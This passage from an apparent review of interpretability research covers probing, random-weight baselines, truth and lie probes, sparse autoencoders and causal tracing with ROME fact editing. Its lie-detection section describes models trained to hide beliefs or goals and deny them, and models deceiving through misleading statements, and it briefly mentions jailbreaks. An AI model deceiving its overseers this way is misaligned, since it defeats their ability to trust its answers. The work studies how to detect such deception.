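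| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after removing the property (%) | Words correct after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

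A probe of BERT could find where phrases start with about 85% accuracy and where they end with about 83%, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information made its predictions much worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions.

The result for grammatical dependency is weaker than it looks. The procedure had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random ones hurt performance almost as much. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. This restored performance for every property except dependency, so in that case the procedure had also removed other information.

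The null result for phrase boundaries is more convincing because the same test clearly detected parts of speech, but it applies only to one layer and one way of running the model. When the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when predicting a missing word. Elazar's team also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. Because the classifiers are linear, the procedure can also leave nonlinearly encoded information in place.

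For the same reason, their remark that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance is too strong. Later layers could still compute the property, as in the earlier example of two neurons whose agreement determines the label.

### Probes on a hundred random networks

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses information, but finding out whether training put that information there requires a different experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found correlations with sentiment in a BERT model with random weights. It also compares probes on each trained model with probes on 100 randomized versions of that model. A layer passes if few or none of the randomized versions support a probe as good as the trained model's.

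The first experiment trains a linear probe on each layer of BERT to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Each probe is trained on 1,000 sentences, using the layer's activations averaged over each sentence. The probes do much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but their accuracy is not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks at any layer.

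A probe can classify sentiment from a random network's activations because the network still gives each word its own vector, so averaging the vectors in a sentence preserves an approximate count of its words. From labelled examples, the probe itself can learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

The second experiment trains probes on 500 sentences to predict each word's part of speech. Accuracy peaks in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found. All layers do well compared with always choosing the most common tag, but only the middle layers do significantly better than the random networks, and their margin over those networks is much smaller than their margin over the most common tag.

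The third experiment concerns a claim about "world models". Gurnee and Tegmark had found that linear probes could read a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations when the model was given the place's name. *The Dead Salmons* repeats the experiment with pythia-160m, a small language model. It randomizes the transformer blocks, the layers that process the text, but keeps the trained word embeddings that feed into them. It scores the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe's predictions account for.

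The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, before any block had processed the names. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did better than the random ones, by about 25 times the random networks' standard deviation in the final layers, so they added something to the map of the world. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would also have credited them with the geography already in the embeddings.

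The layers that failed still contain information about sentiment and parts of speech, since the probes read both properties from them well above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that much of the information about parts of speech is already available in the word embeddings and survives random layers. The comparison measures how much training added to what a linear probe can read at a given layer.

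The experiment undermines the usual evidence that BERT has a sentiment mechanism, but it doesn't show that BERT has none. BERT may compute and use sentiment even in a layer that failed the test. If the words alone already let a probe reach a certain accuracy, the model's computation need not raise it. Averaging over the sentence could also have erased a signal that was strong at one word. Or the test may have been too weak, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and might have been significant with more sentences.

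What the comparison tests also depends on which parts of the network are random. Randomizing everything, as in the film review experiment, tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests whether the blocks added anything to them.

### The search for a truth direction

All these probes learn from labels that people supply, but people don't have labels for some questions. A language model may encode that a statement is false and still output it, because its training rewarded imitating human errors or pleasing a human judge. If its activations contained a direction that represented truth, a researcher could use that direction to find which statements the model encodes as true, regardless of its output.

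In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find such a direction without any labels, using contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS first turns each yes-no question $q_i$ into two texts, $x_i^+$, which answers it "Yes" ("Are cats mammals? Yes"), and $x_i^-$, which answers it "No". Exactly one of the two is true. The most obvious difference between them is the final word, so CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts using their own average.

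A linear probe then assigns each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. A probe could satisfy that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. After training, the probe's answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, so Burns's team scored the probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

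CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS also withstood misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

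Their case for calling the result knowledge rests on uniqueness. They argue that truth has a consistency that few other features of a language model are likely to share. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question has it. Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and define a probe by

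$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The first term of the loss becomes $[h(q_i) - h(q_i)]^2 = 0$. The second term is also 0, because it takes the minimum of two probabilities and one of them is always 0. A probe that counts letters therefore gets a perfect score.

Their second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. If a probe disagrees with an arbitrary rule on some questions, replacing both of its probabilities for each of those questions with one minus their value gives a new probe that follows the rule on every question. Under a symmetrical version of the loss, the new probe scores exactly the same as the old one.

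The theorems show that the loss cannot single out truth, but they don't rule out that training will find it. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations, and training might still find truth before other features, though experiments would have to test this.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On the unmodified prompts, CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and clustering, all predicted well whether the review was positive. With the extra word, their accuracy fell to chance. The two standard methods now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

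A more realistic version of the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar's team note that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents what Alice believes.

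In a third test, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not give her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies but were still accurate on other topics. The standard methods mostly remained accurate.

CCS and principal component analysis also gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict, although principal component analysis does not use consistency. The contrast pairs seem to account for most of the methods' success, with both methods picking out the most prominent difference that remains. That difference may be truth, which would explain the good results on ordinary prompts. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information about the correct answers was still present. But those labels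 record what people believe is true, which is a problem when the model represents something else as true, whether correctly or not.

Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar's team doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs would be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more consistency conditions would not separate the model's beliefs from the others.

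Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and an earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell, which is trained on statements labelled true or false. Neither generalized reliably in basic ways. The clearest failure was that a probe trained on plain statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Adding "not" to a true sentence makes it false, so a probe that tracks truth should change its answer, but one that has learned which words usually go together in true sentences need not. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, even if language models have beliefs, no consistency condition alone can guarantee that a probe has found them.

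Some later work tries to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, and that CCS assumes the next most prominent one is knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar activations first and normalizing each group separately. This can remove a distraction such as "Banana", but it doesn't help determine whether a consistent set of beliefs belongs to the model or to a character it is imitating.

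### Detecting lies

In 2025 and 2026, much of this research turned from finding truth to detecting lies. These lie detectors are typically truth probes that flag statements the model seems to represent as false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that this approach equates deception with lying. He tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A probe for falsehood is not designed to detect such statements.

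Even for plain lies, a test needs examples in which the model really is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Researchers often test lie detectors on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to behave badly. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex with no belief either way. In both cases it isn't lying, and a detector shouldn't flag it. Cooney's team surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so detectors' earlier successes and failures on them are hard to interpret.

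The team trained 13 new models whose written reasoning mentions the hidden belief while their answers deny it. One type believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the team used tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar varies with the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B applied the trained belief in 78% of these tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%.

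All the detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a linear probe from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had selected these models' training examples for reasoning that revealed the belief.

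The Apollo probe scored only 0.52, but it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Its AUROC, which does not depend on where the alarm threshold is set, was 0.75. The threshold, which the team had set using ordinary text, was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the probe's original code set thresholds. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught in the original tests from at least 96% to 73.2%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

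To find out why the scores fell, they also used a prompt instead of training to produce the same hidden beliefs about gender. The Apollo probe was close to chance again, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, so the training was the more likely cause of its drop.

Within months, larger probes did far better in a similar setting. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model should know to be false. They then compared two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from the other. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the lie from the honest denial, but their most flexible probe could tell them apart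 with an AUROC of 0.995. The low scores that Cooney's team reported were therefore at least partly due to the limits of their probes.

Whether the new probe detects belief depends on what counts as belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if any of three conditions holds: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model asserts it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or the model has done well in training that required it to internalize the statement. The third condition, which covers models trained to have a hidden goal, is the most open to dispute, since a model might do equally well in training by learning a reflex instead.

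The probe was trained mostly on lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so it had not simply learned to tell these two models apart. It may still respond to something that merely accompanies a false denial, such as a conflict between what the model says and how it was trained to behave. An experiment like amnesic probing could help test this by removing what the probe detects and checking whether the model still hides its goal.

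## Labelled features in transformers with random weights

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which property to look for. It breaks the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into thousands of "features", and a separate language model then writes a label for each one. These labels can look like an inventory of the concepts inside the transformer even when its weights are random.

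### From activations to labels

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a separate direction in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but they interfere little when only a few concepts are present at once. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover these directions.

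The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild the original vector:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimize

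$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations of 2,304 numbers, with roughly 80 to 320 features active at a time.

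There are too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as early examples of the resulting labels.

A language model also scores each label, in one of three ways. In detection scoring, it reads the label and predicts which texts in a new set activate the feature. In fuzzing, the researcher marks some words in each text, and the language model judges whether those are the words that activate the feature. In simulation, which takes the most compute, the language model predicts how strongly the feature activates at each word, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

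The question "What does this feature mean?" assumes that later layers of the network treat the feature as a distinct piece of information. The three scores measure how well a label predicts which texts activate the feature, so they don't test this assumption. A feature that responds to the word "small" will get an accurate label and a high score even in a network that doesn't use the word.

### Similar scores from random networks

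Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three kinds of random counterpart. The first kind had the weights from before training. For the second, they replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was like the second but kept the trained matrices that turn words into vectors at the input and vectors back into words at the output. As a control that should fail, they also ran the trained models with new random noise in place of a word's vector each time the word appeared.

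Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for both. The labels distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found a clear difference. A researcher who checked the method only on a small model could therefore have been falsely reassured about larger ones.

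Some of the labels sound abstract. In a random network that kept its trained word vectors, one feature in layer 24 was labelled as nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs. Its strongest activations were all on the word "tasks". In another random network, a feature labelled as people or entities with authority over something responded most strongly to "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

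Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random networks. They took the texts that most strongly activated a feature and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represented more abstract things. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

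The noise control had the highest entropy and the worst labels, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful. The trained models stood out because some of their features had both high entropy and high label scores, meaning that each responded to many different words that one description still covered. In random networks, labels generally got worse as the variety of words increased.

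### Where the structure comes from

One proposed cause is that text is already sparse. Any given word or topic is absent from most passages, and a random network does not destroy that pattern. Suppose the vector entering a layer is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of what is present in the text, the columns of $D$ are the corresponding directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

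$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the sparse list $z$ the same. An autoencoder that could recover $z$ before the multiplication may still recover it afterwards. This also fits the failure of the noise control, where words had no fixed vectors and so no stable directions to recover.

Heap and colleagues note that in chess, by contrast, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the way a word is. Sparse autoencoders had already extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

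The other proposed cause is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When the team passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could reconstruct the output more sparsely than the input at the same accuracy. Even Gaussian noise looked fairly sparse after passing through such a network. The team leaves open which cause matters more in transformers.

On either account, the autoencoder may be describing the random network correctly. The network's activations carry the identity of the word, just as random BERT's activations carried enough information about the words for a probe to classify sentiment. But this does not show that the network learned the feature or uses it for anything.

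Other methods of finding features can pass the same check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a transformer's own dimensions, without training an autoencoder. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on versions with random weights. In two of the random models, none of the 175 candidates reached 0.75, the score that counted as a discovery. In the third, Mistral 7B, 11 did. A separate unsupervised search found one supposed feature in random Mistral, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The paper used only one set of random weights per model, but it does show that the method can return almost no features when the weights are random.

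### Random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They first tested whether autoencoders recover known features, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each produced reconstructions that explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

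The experiment on real activations, taken from the language model Gemma-2-2B, compared an ordinary autoencoder with three restricted ones. The first had a decoder frozen at random directions, and the second had a frozen random encoder. The third could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probe accuracy using one feature | Editing score |
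|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

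Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines "match" full training, which is too strong. Across all their models and layers, full training gave significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The baseline that came closest was also the least random. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline could still learn a lot. However, when the limit was raised from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.681.

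The probing result weakens the usual evidence most. The best single feature was only about three points less accurate with a completely random decoder than with a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of features will align with almost any concept by chance.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the model's activations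 directly.

The team chose a method for each task using validation data and then measured it on separate test data, because trying many probes and reporting the best test result would have overstated the autoencoders' performance. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. The probes brought no meaningful gain when training data were scarce or one class was rare. They did worse than logistic regression when labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts.

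One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" did so almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. It tracked something closer to an English expression than to the concept its label named. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a similar case, in which a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat transcripts did not generalize to ordinary web text. Labels can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni's team found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

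Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use them to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

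A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe had combined many others. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. By December, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a wider move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods that researchers can test on today's models.

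### What the defenders say

Sam Marks argued that the DeepMind results did not test whether autoencoders decompose activations correctly. Even a perfect decomposition might not produce better probes, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts does not necessarily generalize better than one that uses everything. He would accept a test in which people read the labels and decide which features a classifier may use. Kantamneni's team had tried something similar, using a language model to rank features by relevance. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, which was small compared with the drop caused by altering the texts.

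Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful when the concept is unknown, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on some news headlines and not others. In the failed applications, they point out, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or make a model express it, which prompting and ordinary probes do well. Smith and colleagues partly agree, having found autoencoders helpful for spotting accidental patterns in their data.

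This defence is convincing for headlines because the researcher can check the proposed concept on new headlines. It doesn't matter whether the language model uses the concept, and a feature from a random network might work just as well. Peng's other example is finding out which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers. This question presupposes that the model uses such concepts, so a researcher needs evidence from interventions as well as a plausible label.

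Smith and colleagues point out that average label scores usually count every feature equally, however often it is active. Suppose 990 features are each active on one token in 10,000 and have label scores of 0.9, while 10 features are each active on every second token and have scores of 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90. Weighting the scores by how often each feature is active gives about 0.51, which better reflects how much of the autoencoder's activity the labels explain.

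Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured whether features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

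Removing the stable features harmed the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team removed more unstable features because they are active less often. This is better evidence than a label score because it measures an effect on the model's output.

The unstable features from different runs lay in largely the same region of activation space, so they were not simply noise, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. A researcher who asks which feature in the region represents a concept may therefore get a different answer from each run.

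## Asking where a fact is stored

The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the model's weights. People who want to correct an outdated fact or delete someone's phone number would like to know which weights are involved. Anyone who asks "Where does the model store this fact?" assumes that the fact has a location. Anyone who plans to act on the answer also assumes that this location is the right place to make the change.

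### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a fact is stored by damaging a prompt and then repairing the model's internal state piece by piece. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. Each layer adds two terms to it:

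$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term $a$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

Causal tracing runs the model three times for each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and the researcher records every hidden state and the probability $P[o]$ of the correct answer $o$.
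2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the probability usually falls, to $P_*[o]$.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but copies one hidden state back in from the clean run.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that its restoration recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

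Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from them. The peak in the middle layers, several words earlier, was a new finding.

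When Meng's team restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points at the subject's last token and attention for only 1.6. In another test, they restored a hidden state but held the MLPs on that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect must depend on what the MLPs above them do with the subject. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

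Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the hidden state, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. On this reading, the peak marks where the fact is stored.

### ROME

To test the idea, they wrote new facts into those layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a lookup table, in which a key vector $k$ represents the subject and $Wk$ gives the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$ by averaging the MLP's activations over short texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

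$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the table now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur. Including it limits unwanted changes to other entries.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine.

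Meng's team also tried ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, close to the peak from causal tracing, and they took this to confirm that the facts are stored there. But they had also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but is little evidence of which layer held the original.

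### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The agreement that Meng's team found was between averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but edits within that range still worked.

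For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues calculated the fraction of the lost probability that restoration recovered. In their Space Needle example, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would count as 0.5. They then edited the fact at that layer and calculated a rewrite score, the increase in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

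They also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The table gives each regression's R², the share of variation it explains. Storage might matter more for other kinds of edit, so they also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing.

| Edit | R², layer only | R², tracing only | R², both |
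|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact (ROME) | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false fact (ROME), scored on paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Erase the fact (ROME) | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Strengthen the fact (ROME) | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.880 |
| Force the right answer from a noisy subject (fine-tuning five layers) | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The first row is limited evidence because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain once the regression accounts for the layer. The paraphrase scores are a better test because the choice of layer leaves most of their variation unexplained, and tracing still added only 2.4 points to the explained variation. Across all five editing tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 points for rewrite scores. The conclusion also held for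 GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and when the team set activations to zero instead of restoring them.

Restoring the states found by tracing does bring the answer back. The mistake was to assume that the place where restoration helps most is also the place to edit. Asking "Which layer must I change?" presupposes that one layer is special for that fact, when editing almost any layer would work.

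Later work supports this. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer to find the best layer for that fact, then compared the results with using one fixed layer for all facts. On GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer scored 0.987 on the dataset from Meng's study, against 1.000 for choosing the best layer for each fact. The gap was wider on a set of biographies, at 0.826 against 0.890, but the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 0.689. The best layers varied much more between models than between datasets, so they seem to depend more on the model than on the fact. Tracing chose better layers than random selection, so it has some value for setting up an editor, but a gradient-based method usually did better.

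### Why tracing and editing disagree

Perhaps each fact is spread over so many layers that an edit anywhere changes part of it. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still explained only 0.2 points more of the variation in ROME's success. This is evidence against the idea, but it isn't conclusive, because the team used tracing to decide which facts were concentrated. If tracing does not measure storage, those facts may be as widely spread as the rest. Tracing also has trouble isolating a single layer. Restoring one MLP's output usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in Meng's study and five in this one.

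Another explanation is that tracing follows information through the model without showing which weights supplied it. A restored hidden state contains the results of all the computation up to that point. It might already contain "Seattle", or it might only identify the Space Needle again, in which case later layers supply the city. The model would recover the answer either way. Hase and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. In their view, tracing shows where a running model carries factual information, while editing depends on where one can best change the model's output.

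A more direct way to study storage is to move weights instead of activations. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) takes a model that has learned new facts through fine-tuning and transfers its weights into the original model at chosen tokens and components. The model could retrieve the new facts through either the tokens naming the people or things involved or the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was close to zero when the transfer left out both. Retrieval at the last token relied partly on MLPs, whereas in Meng's traces the effect at that position appeared to come mainly from attention. The experiment used small models and artificial facts, so this difference may not carry over to facts from ordinary training. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines causal tracing with a similar weight transfer to choose which layers to change so that a vision-language model forgets a person's identity.

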